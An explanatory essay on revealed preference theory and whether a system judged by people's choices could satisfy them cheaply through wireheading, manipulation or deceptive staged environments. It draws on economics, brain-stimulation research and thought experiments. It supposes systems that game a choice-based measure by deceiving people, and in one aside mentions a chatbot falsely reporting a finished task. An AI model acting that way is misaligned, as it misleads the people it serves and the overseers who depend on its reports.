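# Can revealed preferences be satisfied cheaply through wireheading or manipulation?

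## What is a revealed preference, and how could one be satisfied cheaply?

A revealed preference is a ranking of options that an observer infers from what a person chooses when other options are available. Someone who buys tea at a counter that sells coffee for the same price has revealed a preference for tea over coffee, at least on that occasion. The idea comes from economics, where it lets researchers study purchases without asking shoppers what they want or how they feel. Other industries now infer preferences in much the same way. For example, a company that orders its video feed by what users have watched treats each view as evidence of what they want.

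If we judge how well a system serves people by their choices, the obvious way for it to do well is to supply what they already wanted, which is often difficult. But it could also change what they choose, by stimulating the reward circuits of their brains, staging the surroundings they choose in, or talking them into choosing something else. If that is easier, a system could serve people by this measure without being any more intelligent than existing systems. Whether it is easier depends on facts about brains, persuasion and technology. That question is easily confused with the philosophical question of whether such methods would satisfy anybody's preferences.

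### The weak axiom

The American economist Paul Samuelson proposed the method in 1938, in *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*. Earlier economists had explained choices by utility, which they understood as a quantity of pleasure. By the 1930s many theorists had given up on measuring pleasure and kept only the order in which a person ranks things. Samuelson thought this did not go far enough. He argued that if introspection cannot reveal how utility behaves, many will doubt that it can reveal how a person would trade one good for another. And an economist who accepts certain rates of trade only because they lead to plausible market behaviour is arguing in a circle. Samuelson therefore proposed to "start anew" from choices, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006).

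The method's central condition is the weak axiom of revealed preference. The course notes *Revealed Preference*, which accompany a chapter of Hal Varian's economics textbook, define it in terms of direct revealed preference between bundles. A bundle is a quantity of each good on sale, and bundle A is "directly revealed preferred" to bundle B if the person bought A when B cost no more than A. Under the weak axiom, if A is directly revealed preferred to B, and the two bundles differ, then B is not also directly revealed preferred to A.

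Suppose a person buys only bread and cheese. Bundle A is 4 loaves and 3 cheeses, written (4, 3), and bundle B is (6, 1). On Monday bread costs 1 and cheese costs 2. On Friday the prices are swapped.

| | Cost of A = (4, 3) | Cost of B = (6, 1) | The person buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, prices 1 and 2 | 10 | 8 | A |
| Friday, prices 2 and 1 | 11 | 13 | B |

On Monday the person pays 10 for A when they could have bought B for 8, which implies that they rank A above B. On Friday they pay 13 for B when they could have bought A for 11, which implies the opposite, so no single ranking fits both purchases.

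The inconsistency can also be measured in money. Over the week the person spent 23 on the two bundles, and buying them in the opposite order would have cost 19. A trader who noticed this could buy in that opposite order, sell to the person at the going prices, and keep the 4. This resembles, on a small scale, what philosophers call a money pump, a series of trades that each appeal to the person making them but together leave that person steadily poorer.

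The course notes allow for two possible explanations of what went wrong: the person did not pick the best bundle they could afford, or something else about the situation changed and nobody recorded it. The unrecorded change could be that the person's taste for cheese faded during the week, or that a shop assistant spent Friday morning falsely telling customers the cheese had gone off. Error, changed taste and manipulation all leave the same numbers in the table, and the theory gives no way to tell them apart.

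Passing the test doesn't show much either. If a salesman had talked the person into loving cheese before Monday and the effect lasted, the purchases could still satisfy the axiom. Some records pass because they contain almost no information. If the person had bought B on Monday for 8, when A cost 10, and A on Friday for 11, when B cost 13, the other bundle would have cost more than the person spent each day. Those purchases would be consistent, but we couldn't use them to rank A and B.

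Later economists made the method much more powerful. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that, with some further restrictions on choice, Samuelson's approach has the same implications for demand as the older theory of ranked preferences. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function (a formula that gives higher-ranked options higher numbers) from a finite list of purchases. Economists now fit such a function to observed choices and use it to predict others, although the programme originally set out to rid economics of utility.

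This kind of prediction works only if the ranking doesn't change between the old choices and the new ones. That may be a reasonable assumption for groceries over a month, but it is less reasonable when whoever is recording the choices is also trying to change them.

### Is a preference a choice or a state of mind?

The purchase may be evidence of a preference, or it may, together with others like it, simply be the preference. "Revealed preference theory" can mean several things. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, treats it as a broad framework that contains sharply different theories. Beck separates the research programme from two claims, one about evidence (economists should consider only choices) and one about what preferences are (patterns in choice and nothing more). Philosophers argue mostly about the second claim, which Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism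 versus behaviourism in economics*, call behaviourism. They defend the rival view, mentalism, which holds that preferences are real but, like electrons, not directly observed.

Amartya Sen and Daniel Hausman are two of the best-known critics of the behaviourist view. Sen argues that people choose for many reasons, including concern for others and commitment to a tradition or a moral idea. If a nurse takes the night shift so that a colleague can see her children, it would be odd to conclude that nights are better for the nurse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that it does not seem possible to tie preference tightly to both choice and welfare.

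Hausman holds that a preference is a total subjective comparative evaluation, meaning a person's own ranking of the options given everything they consider relevant. Choices come from that ranking together with beliefs, so we can't infer the ranking from a choice without knowing the person's beliefs. Beck illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream, and an observer who infers that Sam prefers wasabi will predict badly what Sam chooses to eat next.

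Beck adds a second standard objection, that a preference can't explain a choice if the two are the same thing. If preferring the vegetarian dish is the same as choosing it, then "she chose it because she preferred it" means "she chose it because she chose it."

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the behavioural reading of preference, though she doesn't doubt that minds exist. People choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of obligation and after long calculation. A theory of consistent choice can cover all of these without specifying which one led to a given choice. Researchers have also applied the theory to rats and pigeons.

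She also thinks that the preferences in economists' models are too finely specified to be states of mind. Take someone who drinks coffee one morning because they like the taste, and tea the next because they have an important meeting and want steady nerves. To fit both choices into one consistent ranking, the economist has to describe the options in great detail: coffee on a day without a meeting, tea on a day with one, and so on for everything else that might matter. Hardly anybody forms attitudes towards options like that. This person's motives are more general: they like the taste of coffee and want to stay calm.

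Beck replies that a preference could be whatever mechanism, conscious or not, produces the whole series of choices, and that a mechanism sensitive to meetings counts as a state of mind. In *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma writes that there is no guarantee that the level of detail at which a person's choices become consistent is also one at which it makes sense to attribute mental preferences to them. An economist who insists on both consistent choices and mental preferences may have to give up one.

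On the problem of belief, however, Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts a "limited mentalism", which requires economists to describe a person's options in a way that fits what the person believes about them. On this account, Sam chose a spoonful of avocado cream. Beck thinks this concedes too much, because the description includes only those of Sam's beliefs about the spoonful that would change the choice, and those are exactly the beliefs that Sam's motives respond to. The economist is therefore still using information about motives.

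Beck's objection looks strong, but we don't need to settle the dispute to address whether preferences can be satisfied cheaply. Given Thoma's concession, both sides agree that a spoonful of wasabi does not satisfy the preference Sam's choice revealed. So even on the best behavioural version of the theory, a system that gets people to choose something by deceiving them about what they are getting has not thereby satisfied the preference behind their choice.

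Changed desires are a harder case. If an advertising campaign leaves a person reliably choosing cheese, with no false beliefs about cheese, a behaviourist has to say that the person now prefers cheese. A mentalist who treats preferences as considered judgements can say that the person keeps buying cheese without really preferring it. Hausman can't easily say this, because his total rankings already reflect everything the person considers relevant, and his account leaves almost no room for choosing against one's preference. So whether mentalism protects people's original preferences depends on which mental state it counts as a preference.

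### Getting what one wants and feeling content

"Satisfaction" is ambiguous too. *Preference satisfaction* means that what the person prefers is actually the case. Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* defines a preference that p as satisfied if and only if p. The person does not have to know about it or feel anything. *Felt satisfaction* is the experience of contentment.

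Suppose a donor pays for a village well and wants it to hold water. Her preference is satisfied if it does, even if she never hears about it and feels nothing. If the well is dry and the charity sends her a photograph of a different one, she feels content even though her preference is not satisfied.

Views about welfare divide along the same line. The Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts a view on which people do better the more their wishes are met with one that identifies welfare with a mental state such as happiness. The mental-state view has trouble with people who are happy although someone is oppressing them. The wish-based view has trouble with wishes that rest on bad information. (Felt satisfaction is not a single thing either, since neuroscientists distinguish wanting a reward from liking it.)

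If the donor gives again next year, her second donation will look the same to the charity whether the well works or the photograph fooled her. A record of choices shows what people did, given what they believed. It doesn't directly show whether their preferences were satisfied or whether they felt satisfied. Most of the appeal of the shortcuts comes from this, because someone who is judged only by the record can improve it without doing anything about the well.

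### Three cheap routes

*Cheap satisfaction* means meeting revealed preferences in one of three ways, using fewer resources or less capability than it would take to supply what people wanted.

*Wireheading* is producing reward by acting directly on the brain's reward circuits, for example with electrodes, instead of through the events that normally cause it. Nicotine is an everyday approximation. It acts on those circuits chemically, so a smoker gets a reward from a cigarette even though nothing else has improved. If the smoker then buys another packet, by the ordinary rules of revealed preference they prefer cigarettes to the other things the money could have bought.

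*Manipulation* is changing a person's beliefs, desires or choices by means that bypass or exploit flaws in their reasoning. Philosophers dispute the exact definition, but some cases are clear. If a hotel advertises "only one room left" on its website when twenty are free, it is using customers' fear of missing out to get bookings without improving the hotel.

An *engineered environment* is one built so that the people in it choose, or believe, what the builder intends. For example, supermarkets put sweets beside the till, where tired shoppers have to wait. Nobody tells the shoppers anything false, and they are free not to buy, but the manager knows roughly how many will buy. A far more ambitious environment would be staged so well that people believed they had what they wanted when they did not.

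One route acts on the reward, another on the person's thinking, and the third on the situation in which the person chooses. But the routes overlap. A web page is both a message and an environment, so the hotel's false notice could fit either of the last two.

### The argument for cheap satisfaction

The case that serving people requires no greater intelligence can be put in four lines.

1. Serving people means meeting their revealed preferences.
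2. Wireheading, manipulation and engineered environments can meet revealed preferences.
3. These routes need less capability than supplying what people wanted.
4. So meeting revealed preferences needs no greater intelligence.

The conclusion rests on premises 2 and 3. Premise 1 makes it matter by turning a result about revealed preferences into a result about serving people. Premise 1 is a claim about value that no experiment could establish, and economists' use of revealed preferences doesn't establish it either. In a 1937 paper on how people weigh the future, Samuelson himself disavowed "any connection between utility as discussed here and any welfare concept." Few philosophers think that satisfying any preference at all makes a person better off, and other preference-based theories of welfare differ over which preferences count.

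Premise 3 is empirical, and as stated it is too weak to support the conclusion. Cheating could take "less capability than supplying the real thing" while both remain out of reach. A simulated island that nobody could tell from a real one might be easier to provide than a private island for every person on Earth, and still be far beyond what anyone can build. The conclusion that cheating takes "no greater intelligence" follows only if existing systems can already do it. The comparison also depends on what the person wants. The easiest way to satisfy someone who wants a sandwich is very probably to make one. Cheating is more likely to be easier when the person wants something like a cure or a close friend.

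Premise 2 is part empirical and part conceptual. Researchers can test whether people will choose brain stimulation over other rewards, and how far persuasion can shift what they buy or believe. Whether the result counts as *meeting* a preference depends on what "meeting" means. It can mean at least three things: that people go on choosing what the system offers, that they feel content, or that what they preferred is actually the case.

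The argument works only if "meeting" a preference means the same thing throughout. Suppose a woman wants close friends and gets a house full of paid actors. She may keep choosing their company and be happy in it, but she does not have close friends. If meeting her preference only requires that she keep choosing the actors, premise 2 is easy to believe, but premise 1 then implies that the actors serve her well, which is much harder to accept. Premise 1 is more plausible if meeting her preference requires that she really has friends, but then the actors are no longer an example of premise 2.

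## What do brain stimulation experiments show about choosing and enjoying?

Wireheading experiments began with rats in the early 1950s, when the psychologist James Olds, then at McGill University, was sending brief shocks into a rat's brain through an implanted wire. According to *James Olds* (1999), a National Academy of Sciences biographical memoir, he noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last shock. Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* that current in certain parts of the brain acts as a reward, meaning that rats repeat whatever brings it.

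### Rats that worked for current

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes experiments on rats with a pair of silver wires, insulated except at the tips, implanted at a chosen point in the brain. Each time a rat stepped on a pedal, it got a shock there lasting at most half a second. The pedal was by the only opening in the box, so rats stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour even when it did nothing, and about five times an hour or less after that. When the shock was rewarding, they pressed the pedal 200 times an hour or more.

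In one early experiment, Olds tried 76 electrode positions, scattered as randomly as he could. Rats worked to get current at 36 of them, avoided it at 11, and showed no interest at the other 29. How fast they pressed depended on the site.

| Position of the electrode | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Tegmentum, in the midbrain | up to 7,000 |
| Rear of the hypothalamus | about 5,000 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
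| Preoptic area | about 3,000 |
| Front of the forebrain | about 200 |

The hypothalamus is a small region at the base of the brain that helps control hunger, thirst and sex. A stronger current reaches cells further from the tip of the wire, and at some sites the rats pressed faster and faster as Olds turned it up. He inferred that the top rate probably depends on how many reward cells surround the tip, so the table may not be a ranking of pleasures.

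Olds also worried that the pressing might be a compulsion caused by confinement in a small box, so he made rats run a maze for brain stimulation. Their first run of the day averaged over 100 seconds on day one and 12 seconds by day four, even though they had not yet received any stimulation that day. In another test, rats had to cross an electrified grid to get from one lever to the next, and Olds raised the shock until they stopped crossing. Well-fed rats tolerated much stronger shocks for stimulation than rats that had not eaten for 24 hours tolerated for food.

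Given constant access, rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed for stimulation until they were physically exhausted. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate. With electrodes further forward in the brain, the desire for stimulation was more like an appetite that could be satisfied. A rat that pressed 1,000 times a day when it had one hour of access still pressed only 1,000 times a day when it had 24 hours of access.

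These tests show that the pressing was more than an involuntary movement, since the rats learned routes and overcame obstacles to get the current, as they do for food. But the tests hardly count as choices between current and food, because Olds measured how hard rats worked for each on separate runs and compared the results. In the pedal box, the rats could only press or not press.

Another of his results fits badly with the idea that the stimulation feels like a satisfied appetite. In the hypothalamus, the sites where stimulation made rats eat more were usually the ones where they pressed fastest for it. One rat, stimulated at a site in the forebrain, ate almost 50 percent more and pressed over 1,000 times an hour for the stimulation. If the stimulation had felt like a full meal, the rat should have lost interest in its food.

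### What patients did and what they said

Rats can't describe what brain stimulation feels like. Patients of Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, were among the first people who could. One was a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* recounts that Heath's group gave him a lever and a button and varied which electrode each one switched on.

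In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, Heath (1963) concluded from two patients that people will stimulate parts of their brains at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. In a passage on HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, the physiologist José Delgado described a man with narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep without warning, who had a small stimulator with a counter for seventeen weeks. The button he pressed most made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious. It also greatly relieved his narcolepsy, so he had a reason to press it whether or not he enjoyed it.

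Heath's most notorious experiment involved a 24-year-old gay man he called B-19. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to "Cure" Homosexuality* traces it to two papers that Heath published in 1972. In one three-hour session, B-19 stimulated himself some 1,500 times. The web page *Robert Heath* quotes Heath and his co-author Charles Moan, who wrote that B-19 felt "an almost overwhelming euphoria and elation" and protested vigorously when they disconnected him. This suggests that he enjoyed the stimulation, but the description comes from the experimenters, whose attempt to change his sexuality depended on the current being pleasant.

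*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a much less happy case. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the report at length. A 48-year-old woman had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain, and found that it also produced erotic sensations. She usually ran the device at 75 percent of its maximum, with short bursts at full strength, and never reached orgasm. At her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. She developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial, and she often tampered with the device to make it stronger. She continued despite episodes of racing heartbeat and, later, attacks of anxiety and almost complete inactivity.

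At times she begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back. No single ranking fits both choices, just as none fitted the purchases of bread and cheese.

Some electrodes do seem to produce intense pleasure. *Rewiring reward in addiction* (2026), a review of brain surgery for addiction, includes a study in which heroin-dependent patients felt a heroin-like euphoria when surgeons stimulated their brains during an operation. Surbeck, Bouthillier and Nguyen (2013), in *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes*, produced orgasmic ecstasy in an epilepsy patient and knew of no earlier report of it occurring on its own. Mind Hacks also mentions a 2005 case in which a man with Parkinson's disease grew fond of a "morphine like" feeling he got from switching his implant on and off. What patients felt varied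 a great deal, and how eagerly they stimulated themselves was a poor guide to it.

### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has a theory that would explain this. He argues that the brain has partly separate systems for *wanting* a reward and *liking* it. Wanting is the pull, not necessarily conscious, that makes an animal seek the reward and work for it. Liking is the pleasure of having it.

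Wanting is easy to measure by how hard an animal works or how much it eats. Berridge measured liking by facial reactions. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) explains that newborn babies lick their lips at a sweet taste and grimace at a bitter one, and that apes, monkeys and rats react similarly. An experimenter can squirt sugar water into a rat's mouth and count these reactions to measure liking without the rat seeking anything.

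In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, carried pleasure. Berridge thought so too, until he and his colleagues blocked dopamine. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the striatum, a region central to reward and movement. These rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. Yet they licked their lips as usual when sugar water reached their mouths, and they could still learn to dislike a taste. When researchers stimulated the dopamine systems instead, rats pursued and ate more food but gave no sign of liking it more.

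Liking depends on much smaller "hotspots", where opioids, the family of chemicals that includes morphine, strengthen reactions to sweetness. Berridge and Kringelbach map one hotspot in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, and a nearby "coldspot" where the same opioid injections weaken those reactions. Injections at either spot made rats more eager to eat, according to a figure caption in *The Psychology of Desire* (Guilford Press, 2015).

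| What researchers did to the rats | Wanting | Liking |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed nearly all dopamine in the striatum | Disappeared | Normal |
| Stimulated dopamine systems | Rose | Unchanged |
| Injected opioids into the hotspot | Rose | Rose by over 200 percent |
| Injected opioids into the coldspot | Rose | Fell by half |

The last row poses the biggest problem for inferring enjoyment from behaviour, because the rats wanted food more while showing half as much liking for its taste.

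Berridge and Kringelbach accept that reactions such as licking the lips can occur without any conscious feeling, but people's own reports also suggest that dopamine affects wanting more than liking. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine cells, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, adds that L-DOPA, a medicine that raises dopamine, doesn't make ordinary people rate their pleasures any higher. When amphetamine releases dopamine, the size of the surge tracks how much more of the drug people want, but it poorly predicts how much they like it.

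Robinson and Berridge describe two experiments in which choosing and enjoying were almost completely separate. In one, cocaine users could press a button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said that both buttons gave them a placebo, and many insisted they were trying the two equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. In the other, researchers stimulated the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, whenever a rat encountered a rod that gave painful shocks. Rats normally avoid such a rod after one or two encounters, but these rats kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. An observer who saw only their choices would have to conclude that they preferred touching the rod to avoiding it.

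### The unhappy wirehead

The blogger Scott Alexander applied this research to economics in *Are wireheads happy?* (2010). Wireheads get upset when someone takes the current away and will do anything to get it back. This makes them look as if they are having fun, but it is evidence of wanting rather than enjoyment. If choice follows wanting, and the electrode drives wanting directly, a person could show the strongest possible revealed preference for the current while barely enjoying it.

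Alexander thinks something milder happens all the time. He rarely feels any desire for Pringles, but after eating one he badly wants a second, although they taste no better than before. He also loved every second of writing a novel, but never got past the second chapter because he couldn't make himself sit down to it. He argues that a man who works overtime for an iPhone and neglects his family may enjoy his family more but be more motivated to get the phone, whereas an economist would conclude that the man values the phone more.

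The rats that went back for painful shocks show that brain stimulation can produce strong choices without pleasure, as the first half of the argument claims. But Alexander's prediction that a person who pays for a wirehead operation will "end up not even being happy" is too strong, because the result depends on which cells the electrode reaches. The heroin-dependent patients felt euphoria, and B-19 may have too.

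One of Alexander's readers objected that he had used "utility" to mean both a number that represents a person's choices and the pleasure or good that utilitarians want to increase. A gap between choice and pleasure is a problem only for someone who treats the two as the same thing. Alexander accepted the criticism. Another reader, who knew the research on happiness well, would still rather get what they wanted than what would make them happy. That preference seems reasonable. A mountaineer can want the summit, hate every hour of the climb and have no regrets, so a lack of enjoyment doesn't show that a preference is fake.

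What makes the wirehead's preference suspect is how it fits with the rest of what the person wants. Robinson and Berridge write that addicts often feel intense urges to take a drug despite a sincere desire to quit. They call this a motivational compulsion, and say that it "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it." It differs from a tic, because addicts plan, bargain and sometimes resist. Whether such an urge counts as a preference depends, as it did with the cheese advertising, on whether preferences are patterns of choice or considered judgements. (The philosopher Chris Heathwood draws a related line between two senses of desire.)

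### When something better is on offer

A lever press shows that an animal prefers the stimulation to the alternatives it has, and in most of these experiments it has very few. Research on addictive drugs has the same weakness. In most drug studies an animal can only take the drug or go without, and when researchers offer other options, most animals turn away from the drug, according to the review *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* (2019).

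In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) gave rats two levers, one that delivered cocaine into a vein and one that gave 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin. Each day the rats tried both levers twice and then made eight choices between them. The rats came to prefer the cocaine lever when it was the only one that worked, but 94 percent of them preferred the saccharin when both levers worked.

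The researchers raised the dose of cocaine sixfold, delayed the saccharin by up to 18 seconds, and quadrupled the number of presses required for either reward, but the rats still preferred saccharin. So did rats that had spent weeks taking cocaine for six hours a day and had more than tripled their intake.

The company of another rat had a similar effect in work by Yavin Shaham's group. *The impact of social variables in preclinical models of cocaine abuse* (2021) explains that the rats first lived in pairs, and later one rat from each pair worked the levers while the other was the social reward. *What does a dollar mean to you?* (2025) summarises a later study in which every rat chose company over cocaine every time, unless the company came after a long delay or with a punishment.

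In the experiments by Lenoir and colleagues, rats chose saccharin over cocaine and cocaine over plain water. That ranking is consistent, and the longer menu revealed more of it without changing the rats' preferences. This matters for whether revealed preferences can be satisfied easily, because whoever controls the menu controls how much of the ranking anyone sees. If the rats can have only cocaine or water, their choices show a strong preference for cocaine, and nobody who reads the record will learn that almost all of them would give it up for something sweet.

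The saccharin result also complicates the idea that choice follows dopamine. Lenoir and colleagues compared earlier measurements and found that cocaine raises dopamine in the lower part of the striatum much more than sugar or saccharin does, yet the rats chose the sweet drink. They suggest that sweetness may work through opioids, or that cocaine has unpleasant effects that make it less attractive. Robinson and Berridge describe dopamine as only one part of the process that produces wanting. An animal might therefore choose a sweet drink over a device that raised its dopamine as far as possible.

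Lenoir and colleagues acknowledge that most monkeys in earlier studies chose high doses of cocaine over dry food, even when they were losing a lot of weight, and that in one study monkeys chose the highest dose over a sugar pellet. The choice also depends on how much effort the alternative takes. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (2010) describes a procedure for finding the point at which rats switch to cocaine, by making sweet water take up to 16 times as much effort to get as the drug.

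Cocaine is also only a rough stand-in for an electrode, because it took about six seconds to act on these rats, while current acts at once. Olds found that rats ran down a runway much faster for current than for food. Portenoy's patient had a family and a life outside the hospital, yet for long periods she chose the stimulator's dial over them. However, Robinson and Berridge report that only 25 to 40 percent of people who try heroin become addicted. Acting directly on the reward circuits can strongly control some people's choices, but so far it hasn't reliably done so for everyone.

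### What the current satisfies

If a wirehead prefers that the current keep flowing, and it does, that preference is satisfied in the strict sense. The wirehead doesn't have to be wrong about anything, unlike a person in Robert Nozick's imagined experience machine, who believes that simulated events are real. Satisfying the preference also takes few resources. Olds did it in the 1950s with silver wire and less than a thousandth of an amp, so for this one preference, the claim that cheating needs no great intelligence is true. But the preference for current usually arises only after the implant is in place, much as the philosopher Derek Parfit's imagined drug creates the craving it then relieves.

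A desire for pleasure is harder to satisfy. According to an explanation Alexander quotes, the brain has several pathways for producing desire, but it has to activate different opioid sites together to increase pleasure. If that is right, the easiest kind of wireheading to build is also the kind people are least likely to enjoy. A better device could target the liking system, which would satisfy someone who wanted only to feel good. Alexander doubts this would be much of an improvement, because it would still be wireheading, with the probe in a different part of the brain.

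Most people also want other things, which brain stimulation doesn't bring about. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* (2026) identified neurons that became active when rats met young companions, and found that rats would work to have those neurons stimulated. The stimulation gives a rat some of the brain activity that goes with company, but doesn't give it a companion. To the extent that Portenoy's patient still wanted to look after herself, be with her family and use the stimulator less, each hour she spent at the dial left those preferences less satisfied.

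## Is a preference satisfied if the person only believes it is?

Unlike an electrode, a staged environment usually works by deceiving people, with sights and conversations that would normally be evidence that they had what they wanted. The donor with a photograph of somebody else's well is a small example, and philosophers have been arguing about a much larger one for fifty years.

### The machine and the businessman

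Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined neuropsychologists who could stimulate your brain to give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while your body floated in a tank. You would pick two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for "ten minutes or ten hours" to pick the next two years' worth. While inside, you wouldn't know about the tank. Other people could plug in too, so you wouldn't need to stay out to look after them.

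Nozick thought we would refuse to plug into the experience machine for life, and gave three reasons. We want to write a novel, not just feel as if we were writing one. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and there is no answer to whether someone who has spent years in a tank is brave or kind. Finally, we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can make.

He then imagined further machines to fill these gaps. One, the result machine, would produce any real-world result you would have produced yourself. If a doctor wants a disease to disappear, a result machine that gets rid of it gives her what she wants. But if she wants to cure it herself, she doesn't get what she wants, whether or not she knows it.

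In a 1994 example that involves no technology, Shelly Kagan describes a businessman who dies happy, believing that his family loves him and that his colleagues and community respect him. They have been deceiving him for their own gain. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains, Kagan compares this life with one that feels identical to him but in which the love and respect are real. It is hard not to think the second life is better.

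### What the preference is about

Most desire theories of well-being, on which a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied, imply that the businessman did not get what he wanted. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A preference has a content, some state of affairs p that the person prefers to be the case.
2. The preference is satisfied if and only if p is the case, which Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, gives as the standard rule.
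3. The businessman prefers that his wife love him. He does not merely prefer to believe that she does.
4. She doesn't love him.
5. So his preference is unsatisfied, however content he feels.

Step 3 is the questionable one. In 1989, Nozick described a very similar man, who enjoys his children's love and his friends' admiration because he thinks they are real. Nozick writes that "he wants them to be so". If the man wanted only to believe that his wife was faithful, a hypnotist who gave him that belief would satisfy him as well as her actual faithfulness would.

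Some preferences are about experience. Someone who goes to a horror film wants to be frightened for two hours, and an actor in a sheet can satisfy that preference because the fright is what the person wanted. But even preferences like this can be harder to satisfy than they look. *Yes, we can! But should we?* (2026) points out that two experiences aren't necessarily identical just because people can't tell the stimuli apart, and that matching behaviour and matching reports don't establish that they are. A machine built to reproduce a taste somebody remembers could pass all of these tests and still fail to reproduce it.

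A few people say they would plug in, which is a problem for desire theories too. If someone wants the simulated life most, a simple desire theory implies that it is the best life for them. *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism* (2017) argues that if the machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is also a serious problem for desire theories. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, also doubts that desire theories avoid the problem. Nozick himself thought that contact with reality is important whether or not we want it. These are objections to a theory of what is good for people. They don't affect the five steps, because someone who wants a simulation and knowingly gets one has a satisfied preference.

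### If he never finds out

Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it, so on their view the businessman lost nothing. Other mental-state theorists agree, because they think what never affects a person's consciousness can't be good or bad for that person. The hedonists Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest that the honest life seems better because people are partly judging it morally, since it contributes something to the world and the deceived one doesn't.

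A hedonist can accept all five steps but denies that an unsatisfied preference matters, and so denies that serving people means meeting their preferences. Hedonism therefore offers little support for the claim that the businessman's family *satisfied* his preferences by lying to him. At most, it implies that they did him no harm.

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, describes a theory of desire that counts only preferences about features of our lives that we can detect by introspection. On this view, your preference not to be deceived is satisfied if you believe you aren't being deceived. He contrasts it with the Success Theory, which counts all our preferences about our own lives, so deception is bad for you even if you never discover it.

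Parfit also gives the best reason for an awareness requirement. You meet a stranger with a disease that everyone believes is fatal, and you strongly want the stranger to recover. You never meet again, and the stranger recovers without your knowing. It is hard to believe that the recovery made your life better. Heathwood proposes that satisfying a desire benefits you only if you are aware that it has been satisfied.

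Awareness is required here in addition to truth, so deceiving someone into believing their desire is fulfilled doesn't satisfy it. The table applies three theories to the businessman's desire for his wife's love.

| The facts | Standard desire theory | Theory that requires awareness | Theory on which belief is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| She loves him, and he knows it | Good for him | Good for him | Good for him |
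| She loves him, but he thinks she doesn't | Good for him | Neither | Bad for him |
| She doesn't love him, but he thinks she does | Bad for him | Neither | Good for him |
| She doesn't love him, and he knows it | Bad for him | Bad for him | Bad for him |

With an awareness requirement, the deception neither benefits nor harms the businessman. Many people find it hard to accept that a secret affair doesn't harm him. The lie is good for him only if believing that a preference is satisfied is enough, and a theory that says so is more or less no longer about getting what one wants.

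People who aren't philosophers seem to give weight to both a person's state of mind and their actual circumstances. *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* describes a survey in which Dan Haybron told participants about a man who thinks his life is going well when it is going catastrophically badly. They judged that he was happy but lacked well-being. In a later series of studies, *Happiness and well-being* (Kneer and Haybron, 2024) found that such judgements depend far more on the person's state of mind than on external conditions.

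### Why the choices look the same

In both of the lives Kagan describes, the businessman wants the same things and sees the same evidence, so he forms the same beliefs and makes the same choices. He comes home every evening, buys the anniversary present and puts more money into the firm. A complete record of his choices would therefore be identical in both lives, even though his preferences are satisfied in only one.

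A cleverer analysis wouldn't help, because any calculation gives the same answer when the inputs are the same. If a system earns its score from the record, it scores equally well for the real thing and for a perfect fake, and better for the fake per pound spent if the fake is cheaper. (A chatbot that falsely reports that it has finished a task exploits the same gap.)

The most direct way to tell the two cases apart is to check the well. That gives you evidence about the world, but to use it you have to know what the person wanted. Their choices can help show this only if they are choices about deception.

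People can show that they care about more than belief by refusing in advance to be deceived. House buyers pay surveyors and shareholders pay auditors, but this is weak evidence, because someone who cared only about their future experiences would also want to know whether the roof leaks. A better test would involve something the person will never experience. Suppose an insurer offered a worthless life insurance policy at half price, along with a pill that makes the buyer forget it is worthless. The buyer would get the same peace of mind for less money and would die before the family found out. I doubt many parents would take the offer. A parent who refused, knowing all this, would reveal a preference for actually providing for their family over just believing they had.

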